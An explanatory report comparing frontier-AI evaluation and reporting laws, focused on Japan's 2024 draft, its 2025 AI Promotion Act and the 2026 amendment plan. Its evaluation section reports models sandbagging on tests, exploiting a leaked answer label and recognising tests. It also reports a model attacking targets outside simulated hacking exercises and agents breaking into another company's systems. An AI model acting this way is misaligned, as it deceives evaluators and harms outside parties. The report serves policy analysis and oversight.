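# Mandatory evaluation and reporting duties for frontier AI developers: Japan, the EU, the United States and others compared

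## What the duties are and why governments began to impose them

Mandatory evaluation and reporting duties for frontier AI legally require companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, disclose the results, or notify an authority when something goes wrong. As of early December 2026, the European Union, China, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such duties, though some do not apply yet. Japan passed an AI act without penalties in 2025, and its government now plans to add duties. In the United Kingdom, a government institute tests models by agreement with developers, who have no statutory duty to take part.

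### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, each of which can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Which models qualify changes every few months, but a statute needs a more stable criterion. Legislators have often set a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

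Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over 10^25, one of the thresholds now in law. Another is ten times higher, at 10^26.

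Training compute is a convenient measure for legislators because developers can calculate it before running any tests, and because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But it is a rough proxy for capability, since developers can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power on each answer, which the training total does not count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, warn that this may weaken thresholds based on training compute. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no compute threshold. Their definition is based on what regulators care about, but if a law used it, developers could not be sure whether the rules covered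 a model until someone had tested it.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before users get it. Large developers publish the results in a document called a system card. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports results that changed what the company did. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the top level of its own scale for cyber risk.

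The developer first chooses which harms to test for. Most companies concentrate on cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, where a system acts outside human direction, though they use different labels. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, tested its Opus 4.8 model for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and "high-stakes misalignment", and ran separate cyber tests. Evaluators then work out how each harm would happen. OpenAI's cyber scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

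The developer next defines a threshold in words, before anyone sees a score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, defines the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In biology, the lower level, "High", means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" includes helping an expert create a new one. Anthropic similarly distinguishes existing weapons from novel ones.

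Someone then has to turn the words into numbers, and this step involves much of the judgement, though that is easy to miss. For some of its laboratory tests, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score among human experts. For three new tests at the Critical level, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the resulting figures preliminary.

Once the threshold is set, evaluators try to get the model to show everything it can do, a step known as elicitation. A model that refuses a question, or lacks a tool that an attacker would give it, scores below its real ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. Astra scored 63%, under the 80% expert baseline that serves as the threshold. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to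 90%, above the threshold.

Elicitation has to go further for an open-weight model because anyone can download and alter its trained parameters. Before releasing one in 2025, OpenAI retrained it for harmful use, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the altered version scored below o3, one of the company's closed models, and that this result contributed to the decision to release the model.

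OpenAI first tested Astra's cyber ability on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI did not fully trust the result, because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it assembled 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without offering any advice. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

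Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence was therefore mixed, since the Critical threshold depends on hardened targets, and OpenAI chose the stricter label.

The developer also has to test whether it can keep people from misusing the model. Much of this work is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model do harmful things. Without the filters that surround it in public use, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick earlier models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms attacked Astra with its filters in place and found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. On biology, SecureBio, a non-profit research group, found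 that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse. That is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had already put the best performers on the same test above 90%.

The last step is the decision to release, which OpenAI's leadership makes on the recommendation of an internal safety group. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, some of them in response to an incident that summer in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test. It then released the model with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated the company's previous flagship one level lower only eight weeks earlier, and legislatures move much more slowly than that.

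### Where the tests fall short

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more ability. A test can therefore show that a dangerous ability exists but cannot fully rule one out, and this limits any law that relies on testing. Bengio and colleagues add that in some experiments models performed worse during evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. Some tests are also faulty. In one biology task, a few early versions of Astra worked out the number of correct answers from a label, "single_true", that the test's designers had left in the software.

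A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, read Astra's written reasoning and found remarks about being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest setting. The comparable figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 28%. Apollo had seen little misbehaviour, but concluded that under these conditions it could infer little from the low rates about how the model would behave elsewhere.

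Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. The institute did not assume this was the case, because other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

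Testing time is also short. Apollo had three days with Astra, and access to the model's reasoning on only two of them. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". The pressure is commercial, since a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not.

Even a careful test measures behaviour only under test conditions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between pre-release results and behaviour in use. They cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. No amount of testing before release would completely close such a gap, which is the main argument for making developers report what goes wrong afterwards.

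### Who does the testing

Three kinds of tester evaluated Astra, and it matters which kind a law refers to. The developer has by far the deepest access, but it also loses the most from a bad result. OpenAI could replay more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's work to compare how the old and new models handled them, and it could run versions of Astra built not to refuse.

Outside organisations such as Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio have less at stake in the launch, but the developer decides what they see and when. Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. A state body such as the British institute can bring knowledge of threats that a private firm may not have, and it does not depend on the developer for business. Without a legal right of access, though, it also works on the developer's terms. In Astra's case, the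 public could read the findings of all three in a document that OpenAI wrote and published.

### Five separate duties

These laws draw on five duties, and each country has combined them differently. The word "evaluation" in a law's title is therefore a poor guide to what the law requires.

A duty to test requires the developer to run evaluations and usually to act on the results. Under a duty to publish, the developer must release documents, typically its safety framework and a report on each new model. The safety framework is its written policy on which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous and what it does when it finds them. A law can require publication while imposing hardly any duty to test. The company must then publish a framework and follow it, but it chooses its own tests and decides what counts as passing.

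A duty to report to the state can cover material that a developer would never publish, such as the details of a weakness that attackers could use. It also covers reportable incidents, which are events that a developer must report to an authority within a set time. Some reporting duties extend to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Astra shows why that matters, since OpenAI's own rules called for safeguards while only its staff were using the model.

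A duty to admit outside testers requires the developer to give someone else access to the model itself. This differs from an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the company did what the law or its own framework requires. An auditor can do this from documents and interviews, without access to the model.

The most intrusive duty makes it unlawful to release a model without the authority's approval. Governments can also influence a launch without such a duty. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. A duty to obtain approval would have settled in advance what happens if a company refuses such a request.

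### From promises to law

Governments first asked developers to do most of this voluntarily. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that internal and external experts would test their models before release, and that they would share information about risks with governments and each other. The promise to test covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. In October 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Under the code, developers should assess risks before and after release and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. At least 20 developers have since published reports under its reporting framework, according to Bengio and colleagues.

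The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they call for tests and what the company commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Companies kept their promises unevenly, and no signatory faced a penalty for breaking them.

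Bengio and colleagues describe problems that amount to a case for regulation, though they take no position on it themselves. Developers hold information about their models that governments lack. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, and a company that tests thoroughly may fall behind one that does not. Voluntary promises solve none of these problems and bind only the companies that sign them. The risks had also become less hypothetical by 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act turned parts of the earlier promises into legal requirements, but binding rules were still the exception when Bengio and colleagues' review appeared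 in February 2026. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

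## Japan's 2024 draft law and the 2025 act passed in its place

In February 2024, five legal specialists presented Japan's first plan for binding duties, a draft "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI", to the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The draft would have required developers of the largest models to test them, bring in outside testers and report regularly to the state, which could have inspected the companies and imposed penalties. The government did not adopt the draft, and in May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act instead. The act requires companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for refusing.

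### The case for a law

Four of the five specialists were practising lawyers, and the fifth was a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Their *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) is a set of slides with no statutory text. It lists unsettled questions for most of its provisions.

The main worry behind the 2024 draft law was that the Japanese government would lack information about frontier models. Japan relied on guidelines, while the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules. Two scenarios showed how this could cause problems. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process launches a service in Japan on its own frontier model. The government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk. In the second, a large American developer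 voluntarily shares some information in normal times, but after an incident it deals first with the American and European regulators that have legal powers over it. The Japanese government then learns less than those regulators, and later, while the damage may be spreading.

### Designating the developers

The state would have designated certain companies as "specified AI foundation model developers" based on the scale and purpose of their models. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can run on.) The draft set no threshold, but it listed possible criteria: the number of parameters, the training data and whether the model is general-purpose. Its examples did not include training compute, which the EU and the United States were using.

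They also left open whether the state would pick the companies itself or wait for them to register. Either approach would require a further power, perhaps to investigate firms the state did not yet regulate or to penalize firms that failed to register. Nor did they settle whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law firm's English summary, adds that the plan was not meant to cover small models or start-ups.

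### The seven duties

A designated developer would have had to set up arrangements for seven things:

1. Testing the safety of AI in particularly high-risk areas, both in-house and through outsiders, for example by red teaming.
2. Sharing information about risks with other companies and with the government.
3. Investing in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters).
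4. Having third parties find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Adopting a mechanism that tells users when they are dealing with generative AI.
6. Publishing what the AI can do and where its limits lie.
7. Promoting research on the risks that AI poses to society.

The list follows the 2023 White House commitments almost item by item. It omits only the promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

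The draft required developers to have these arrangements in place, but it set no safety standard for models and did not require developers to finish testing before release. It also did not define "particularly high-risk areas", though the American text it drew on mentions biological and cyber risks.

The proposal would have left most of the missing detail to industry through co-regulation, in which the statute states each duty in general terms and companies or their trade associations write and publish the detailed standards. The idea came partly from the EU, where standards bodies work out the technical requirements behind product law. Atsumi & Sakai give the scale and frequency of red teaming as examples of what the private sector would decide. Industry can update such standards much faster than the Diet can amend a law. But companies would also have written the tests they had to pass,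 and the proposal left open how far other interested groups should take part and whether private bodies should certify the results.

### Reports, inspections and penalties

Designated developers would have reported regularly on how they were meeting the seven duties, either to the government or to a third party such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up that same month. The draft left open whether developers should also publish these reports. The government would then have reviewed the reports, consulting other interested parties if it chose, and published its assessment. In some cases it could have required the developer to correct its practices.

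If a developer failed to meet its duties, or if an incident occurred, the government could have demanded further reports and inspected the company's premises. The draft relied on these powers to help the government learn of incidents promptly. A duty to report incidents within a set time would do this better, because officials have to know that something has happened before they can ask about it.

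The draft is ambiguous about which breaches would carry a penalty. The enforcement slide applies financial surcharges and criminal penalties to breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders. The summary slide omits the word "reporting", so the penalties seem to cover breaches of any of the duties. The difference matters a great deal for safety testing because, on the narrower reading, a developer that skipped its tests and reported doing so would face no penalty until it disobeyed an order to correct the failure. Atsumi & Sakai read the draft this way, which would make the penalties indirect. The draft leaves the amounts, and the cases that would count as crimes, to be decided later. It also suggests that private certifiers could suspend or withdraw a certificate.

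The draft did not require government approval before a release, and Atsumi & Sakai noted that, unlike European law, it did not provide for banning particular models outright.

### The industry's objections

The LDP's project team endorsed the general idea within two months. The LDP's *AI White Paper 2024*, dated 11 April, made voluntary guidelines the basis of Japanese policy but also called on the government to create a minimal legal framework, drawing on the draft, for models with extremely large risks. The party wanted the government to work out more carefully which companies the framework would cover and what they would have to do. The paper also set the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

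BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, filed its objections on the same day. Its *Recommendations on the Draft Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI* (2024) supports the draft's aims but opposes several of its main provisions, beginning with outside testing. BSA asked the party to remove outside testing from the duties altogether, arguing that a team of employees separate from the developers can find the same risks without exposing trade secrets or details that would weaken network security. But Microsoft and Amazon had already promised the White House that they would have their models tested externally, so the objection was more to a legal duty than to the practice. Confidentiality is a real problem, but developers can manage it by restricting what testers see. OpenAI did this when outside firms tested its Astra model in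 2026, although the restrictions also limited what the firms could conclude.

BSA also feared that the fourth duty, on vulnerabilities, implied external audits. It said that few agreed standards existed for auditing AI, so different auditors would measure different things. This was a fair description of auditing in 2024, but the draft probably did not imply audits. The White House commitment behind the fourth duty is to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, which does not require an auditor.

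BSA warned that broad reporting requirements would flood regulators with documents and force companies to disclose confidential material. It wanted officials to explain why they needed each piece of information, keep it confidential, and let developers withhold anything that might contain a trade secret. The first two requests would have placed little burden on the government, but the third could have left developers with little they had to report, since they treat much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model as a trade secret.

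BSA's broadest objection was to what the draft regulated. It preferred rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs, credit or medical treatment, with responsibilities divided between the companies that build a system and those that deploy it. This approach makes sense for discrimination, because the deployer knows how it is using the system. It works less well for the dangers that frontier testing is meant to find, because someone who uses a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

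In May 2024, the government's AI Strategy Team came closest to giving an official answer in its *General Understanding on AI Legal System*, which addresses the same questions as BSA's filing but does not discuss it. The team thought imposing requirements on large developers could be effective, since the whole population might end up using their products, and noted how hard it is to control risks across so many later providers and users. It accepted that standards were unsettled and suggested that a law could set the basic duties while AISI and industry worked out the details together. It also worried that the technology was so opaque that regulators could become captive to the companies they supervised, and it wanted AISI to recruit its own experts.

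### Why the government chose a lighter law

In May 2024 the AI Strategy Team was still undecided about legislation. Some people it heard from expected rules to reassure the public and so increase the use of AI. Others expected compliance costs to discourage companies, and doubted that Japan could enforce its rules against foreign developers.

Two expert panels, the AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group under it, settled the question in an interim report that they discussed on 26 December 2024. Okada, Tonomura and the Hitotsubashi professor, Ikegai, had all helped write the LDP draft. According to the panels' *Summary of Proceedings of the Joint Meeting* (2024), Okada sat on the council and the other two sat on the study group. The panels nevertheless recommended much lighter regulation. The main principle of their *Interim Report (Tentative)* is that regulation by law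 should be "limited to cases where voluntary efforts by business operators cannot be expected".

The panels acknowledged that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but argued that legislators need time to define exactly who is covered and that the rules are then hard to change as the technology develops. They also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule can make them hold back from research or products it does not forbid. The report contains no data to support this claim. The claim also applies only weakly to the LDP draft, which was aimed at the developers of the largest models. The panels themselves observed that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

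They also had doubts about thresholds. Other countries set theirs by training compute or number of users, but models had begun to appear that performed well without being especially large. This is a weak argument against the draft, which had left the criteria open.

The panels preferred to use existing laws first, with each ministry responsible for its own sector. They asked the relevant ministries to consider further what was needed to address cyberattacks and biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The new legislation would therefore not specifically address the dangers that frontier model developers mainly test for.

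The panels agreed with the draft on one point. They concluded that the government could not understand what developers were doing, or investigate a serious incident, unless companies gave it information, and that it needed a legal basis for asking both Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate. But they believed that such a law could work without coercion. They argued that a statute can influence companies' behaviour to some extent by clearly setting out their responsibilities, even if it imposes no restrictions.

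The government then moved quickly. It invited comments on a draft of the interim report from 27 December to 23 January. The panels' *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Interim Report* (2025) records 4,557 comments, 340 from organisations and the rest from individuals. The Cabinet Office wrote an article-by-article explanation of the bill in January, before the panels completed the interim report on 4 February.

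The government publicly justified the bill by pointing to how far Japan had fallen behind in AI. The Cabinet Office's *Overview of the AI Bill* puts private AI investment in 2023 at about $700 million in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. It reports that 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. In a survey it cites, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under current rules, and 77% wanted regulation. The survey results could equally have supported the LDP draft, but the government treated public unease largely as an obstacle to adoption and proposed to reduce it through guidelines and better information.

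### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the act on 28 May 2025. It came partly into force on 4 June and fully on 1 September, when the provisions setting up an AI Strategy Headquarters took effect. The prime minister leads the headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. Much of the act concerns research, computing facilities, training and a national AI plan. It has no category for frontier models and does not require any developer to test a model or report on one. The parts that matter most for frontier developers are Article 7, Article 16 and the review clause.

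Article 7 of the act applies to companies that develop or provide AI products or services, and to any other company that wants to use AI in its business. A bank that buys a chatbot therefore has the same duties as the developer of the model behind it. Companies should try to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and they must cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the act.

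Under the second part, companies "must" cooperate, whereas research institutions and ordinary citizens only have to "endeavour" to do so, according to the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Material for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (January 2025). The Cabinet Office gave companies the stronger duty because of their role in bringing research into everyday use, but a company that refuses still faces no penalty.

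The government may want cooperation with its work under Article 16. It collects information on trends in AI development and use, and analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests. Based on its findings, it gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". This work overlaps with much of the LDP draft's review of developers, but Article 16 omits the regular reports that the review would have examined, the draft's power to inspect premises, and the penalties behind its demands. The AI Strategy Team had reported calls for the government to order improvements or name companies when criminals were likely to misuse their AI, but Article 16 mentions neither power.

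The review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, requires the government to examine how the act is working in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no deadline and, like the other two provisions, carries no penalty.

### What happened when the government asked

There is little public evidence on Article 16. The most important is in an outline that a Cabinet Office working group issued on 18 November 2026. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Revision Outline Limits Penalties to Failures to Report or Obey Orders* (2026), the working group wrote that the government had made inquiries under the article and that in some cases companies had not cooperated. The outline does not identify the companies or the inquiries.

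The body that reported this finding was proposing stronger powers, and it gave no figures, so nobody outside the government can tell how common refusal was. It is also unclear whether the companies were foreign frontier developers, as the LDP drafters had feared, or Japanese firms that merely use AI. A company might have refused because it had something to hide, or because it could not see why the government needed the information. The finding does show that some companies disregarded a duty to cooperate when refusal had no consequences.

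That casts some doubt on the panels' belief that a clearly stated duty would be enough. It also nearly meets their test for regulation, since the government can no longer expect every company to cooperate voluntarily. The working group is now using the review clause to prepare an amendment that would impose safety and reporting duties, backed by penalties.

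## Japan's 2026 plan to add duties and penalties

On 27 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group presented the outline of a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act. Providers of the most capable AI services would have to take safety measures against a few extreme risks, report serious incidents and answer the government's questions. Officials could recommend changes and then order them, and a company that disobeyed an order would face a penalty. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. At the end of November, several of the plan's most important details were still undecided.

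### The ruling party's call for penalties

The government changed course within months. *Still no fines, still no mandates*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on new official AI guidelines, described a system that still relied on voluntary measures. The guidelines encouraged companies to do what was "appropriate" but did not define the term.

The LDP was already asking for more. Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) summarises the recommendations its AI panel drew up that month. The party complained that officials could not make companies answer requests for information, and it asked the government to study penalties for businesses that ignored such requests. Its main examples were deepfakes and foreign services that generated images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters. The party wanted the operators of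 those services to explain their safeguards, handling of training data and any corrections they had made.

The LDP published its full programme on 19 May. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) calls the passage of the 2025 act a starting point and argues that regulation alone cannot keep increasingly powerful AI safe. The party wanted to combine rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better public understanding of AI. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) notes that the programme also raised the possibility of fines under the act.

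The autumn plan applies the party's remedy to different harms. The working group would impose binding duties only for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that behaves unexpectedly, and leave everything else to existing laws and guidelines. So a company that ignored an official inquiry about imitation anime would probably still face no penalty.

### Four weeks of drafting

The government set up the working group because of growing concern that high-performance AI could endanger lives, through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group. Three members, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, helped write the LDP's 2024 draft law. The others are a computer scientist, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

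Most public information about the early meetings comes from Cabinet Office papers, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a small news site, summarised in *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duty and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026). At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that arguing only over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The minutes do not name the members who spoke after him.

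Members found that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases and failed in others, and one suggested that the law might now need to require some disclosures. They also noted that the article applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, so officials may have no basis for demanding a report when harm is only likely. Industry-specific laws do not fill this gap because they apply close to the point of use. One member observed that no rules covered a model's development and experimental stages.

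Several members did not want an AI law to take over problems that privacy law and industry rules could handle, and they warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Another concern was that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden mainly Japanese companies. Some members raised tougher options, including emergency orders and direct criminal penalties where public safety was at stake.

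By the second meeting, on 11 November, the group's secretariat had turned these comments into a narrow proposal. It separated models above a certain level of performance from other AI, and a few specific risks from all others. The secretariat saw a strong case for binding law only for the specific risks of high-performance models. It gave priority to rules for companies that provide AI as a service, because existing industry laws did not cover them. Criminal law and industry rules could handle much of what users do. The draft law would include a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, a power to make recommendations and, where necessary, a power to issue orders backed by penalties.

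The news agency Kyodo reported the proposal the same day. IT Home's *Japanese Government Considers Penalties for Loss of Control of Frontier AI* (2026) relayed Kyodo's report that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to discuss a problem. The government intended to publish its overall plan by the end of the year. On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi had already told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the act.

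On 18 November the group circulated an outline of its conclusions instead of meeting in person. This version separated incident reports from reports on demand and gave Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a larger role. The bill outline followed nine days later.

### Which services the law would cover

The law would cover services that were capable enough and had enough users in Japan. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's description of the 18 November draft, a service would meet the capability test if its AI could play a central role in causing serious harm. The group was considering an exemption for services that are low-risk by design, such as those built for a single purpose.

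The draft sets no numerical threshold for capability. The secretariat had shown members the training-compute thresholds used elsewhere, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in US states. One member objected that the compute needed for a given capability would fall, so the law should also use measurements of what models can do. Those measurements would track the danger more closely, but developers would find out later than under a compute threshold whether the law covers them.

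The group's test of domestic use is meant to limit the law to services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and to let companies recognise that they have duties there. The draft refers to services used "to a certain extent" in the country. Kyodo's later account, relayed in IT Home's *Japan Plans to Amend AI Law* (2026), refers to a certain number of users, with the detailed criteria still to come.

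Companies can easily check their user numbers, but these are a poor guide to danger. Someone abroad could attack a Japanese hospital using a service with hardly any Japanese customers. A user threshold works better for the other purpose, giving companies fair notice. The government could reduce the problem by setting a low threshold or letting officials designate services below it.

Companies that build another developer's model into their own products would have lighter duties, if any. The group thought it reasonable for the provider of the underlying AI to take the safety measures, and wanted to be cautious about imposing the same duties on companies that only use a model the law already covers. A bank that buys a chatbot would therefore probably not have the new safety duty. Ordinary users would face no penalties under the amendment.

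The focus on services also makes it unclear whether the duties would apply to some developers. A company that publishes an open-weight model may never run it as a service, and members had asked at the first meeting what to do about open-weight models whose developers are unknown. Similarly, a model that only its developer's staff use may have no users in Japan. Kyodo describes the companies covered as those that develop and operate high-performance AI and provide a service with users in Japan. If the bill uses that definition, it would leave the gap at the experimental stage largely open.

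### What providers would have to do

The safety duty covers the risks of cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials (CBRNE), and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption. According to Kyodo, a provider would, for example, have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It would also have to stop the AI from breaking into another company's servers on its own, as OpenAI's agents had done during a test that summer.

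These are duties to have safeguards, and the published accounts of the plan do not mention compulsory testing before release. Providers would still have to do some testing, because they cannot know that a model refuses dangerous requests without trying them. But a provider might be free to choose the tests, run them itself and keep the results private until the government asked for them. The 2024 draft law would at least have required arrangements for outside testing. On 11 November the working group had not yet decided how to treat research, development and the provision of services, and later accounts do not specify when the safety duty begins.

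Providers would have to notify the government when serious harm occurred and submit a report when the government demanded one. The 2024 draft had relied on regular reports instead. The new version is better suited to emergencies, but officials would have less routine information about normal development to compare an incident with.

The working group considered it essential for the government to collect information quickly when serious harm has happened or is likely. But as the 18 November draft words it, the duty to report without being asked concerns harm that has occurred. If a company discovered a near miss, such as a model almost escaping a test environment, the government might have to hear about it from someone else before it could demand a report. A bill could fix this by making likely harm reportable too. It would also need a definition of "serious" and a deadline for notification,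 neither of which appears in the published accounts.

AISI's larger role matters because the government cannot recommend better safeguards unless somebody can judge the existing ones. The institute already evaluates the safety of AI models, but the draft does not specify how far its work would expand or whether providers would have to give it access. AISI would need more staff. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about AI policy for businesses, reports that the government's December 2025 AI plan aims to enlarge the institute to about 200 people, about the size of its British counterpart.

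### From a recommendation to a penalty

Under the 27 November outline, as Kyodo describes it, officials who thought a provider's safeguards inadequate would start with a recommendation. If the provider ignored it, they could issue an order, and the provider would face a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), Tuoi Tre News' longer version of the Jiji report, also attaches the penalty to disobeying an order.

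The 18 November draft was less clear about when penalties would apply. Its list of provisions penalises breaches of orders and of the duty to report, but the group's explanation of its approach refers to penalties for companies that do not comply with a demand for a report or with a recommendation. On that wording, a company could face a penalty before receiving an order. The later news reports suggest that, for safety measures, the government has chosen to penalise companies only after they breach an order.

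A similar uncertainty about incidents has larger consequences, and Jiji and Kyodo do not resolve it. If the penalty applies to any breach of the duty to report, a company that conceals a serious incident has already committed an offence. If it applies only when a company refuses a demand, the same company can stay silent until officials discover the incident, then answer their questions and escape punishment. The second reading would make the incident duty very weak, because its purpose is to inform the government of incidents it does not yet know about.

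### The argument over indirect penalties

The working group called its approach "indirect" because it would penalize companies for refusing to comply with the government, not for the unsafe conduct itself. The group wrote that regulating the development and use of AI as such would be inappropriate and that Japan did not need to change its policy of promoting both. It still wanted penalties because the government needs information in a crisis.

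The refusals to answer questions under Article 16 support part of this argument, because a penalty for not answering would address that problem and place little burden on cooperative companies. But the Article 16 cases do not show whether companies would take adequate safety measures without the threat of punishment.

The stronger reason for indirect penalties is that there is no agreed standard for adequate safeguards on a frontier model. Under a direct penalty, a company could break the law by failing to meet a standard it had no way of knowing. With a recommendation, a particular company learns what to change and has a chance to comply or object. Companies may also be more likely to report incidents if a report could not lead directly to a fine.

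An indirect penalty, which applies only if a company disobeys an order, is a weaker deterrent before anything goes wrong. Suppose a company could save an amount S by leaving out a safeguard, the chance that officials would notice is p, and the fine is F. With a direct penalty, the expected fine is p × F, so the company has a financial reason to install the safeguard whenever p × F is greater than S. With an indirect penalty, it can leave the safeguard out and still avoid the fine by installing it when it receives a recommendation or an order. A bigger fine makes the company more likely to obey the order but gives it almost no extra reason to act earlier. Concern about its reputation, lawsuits or the laws of other countries might still give it a reason.

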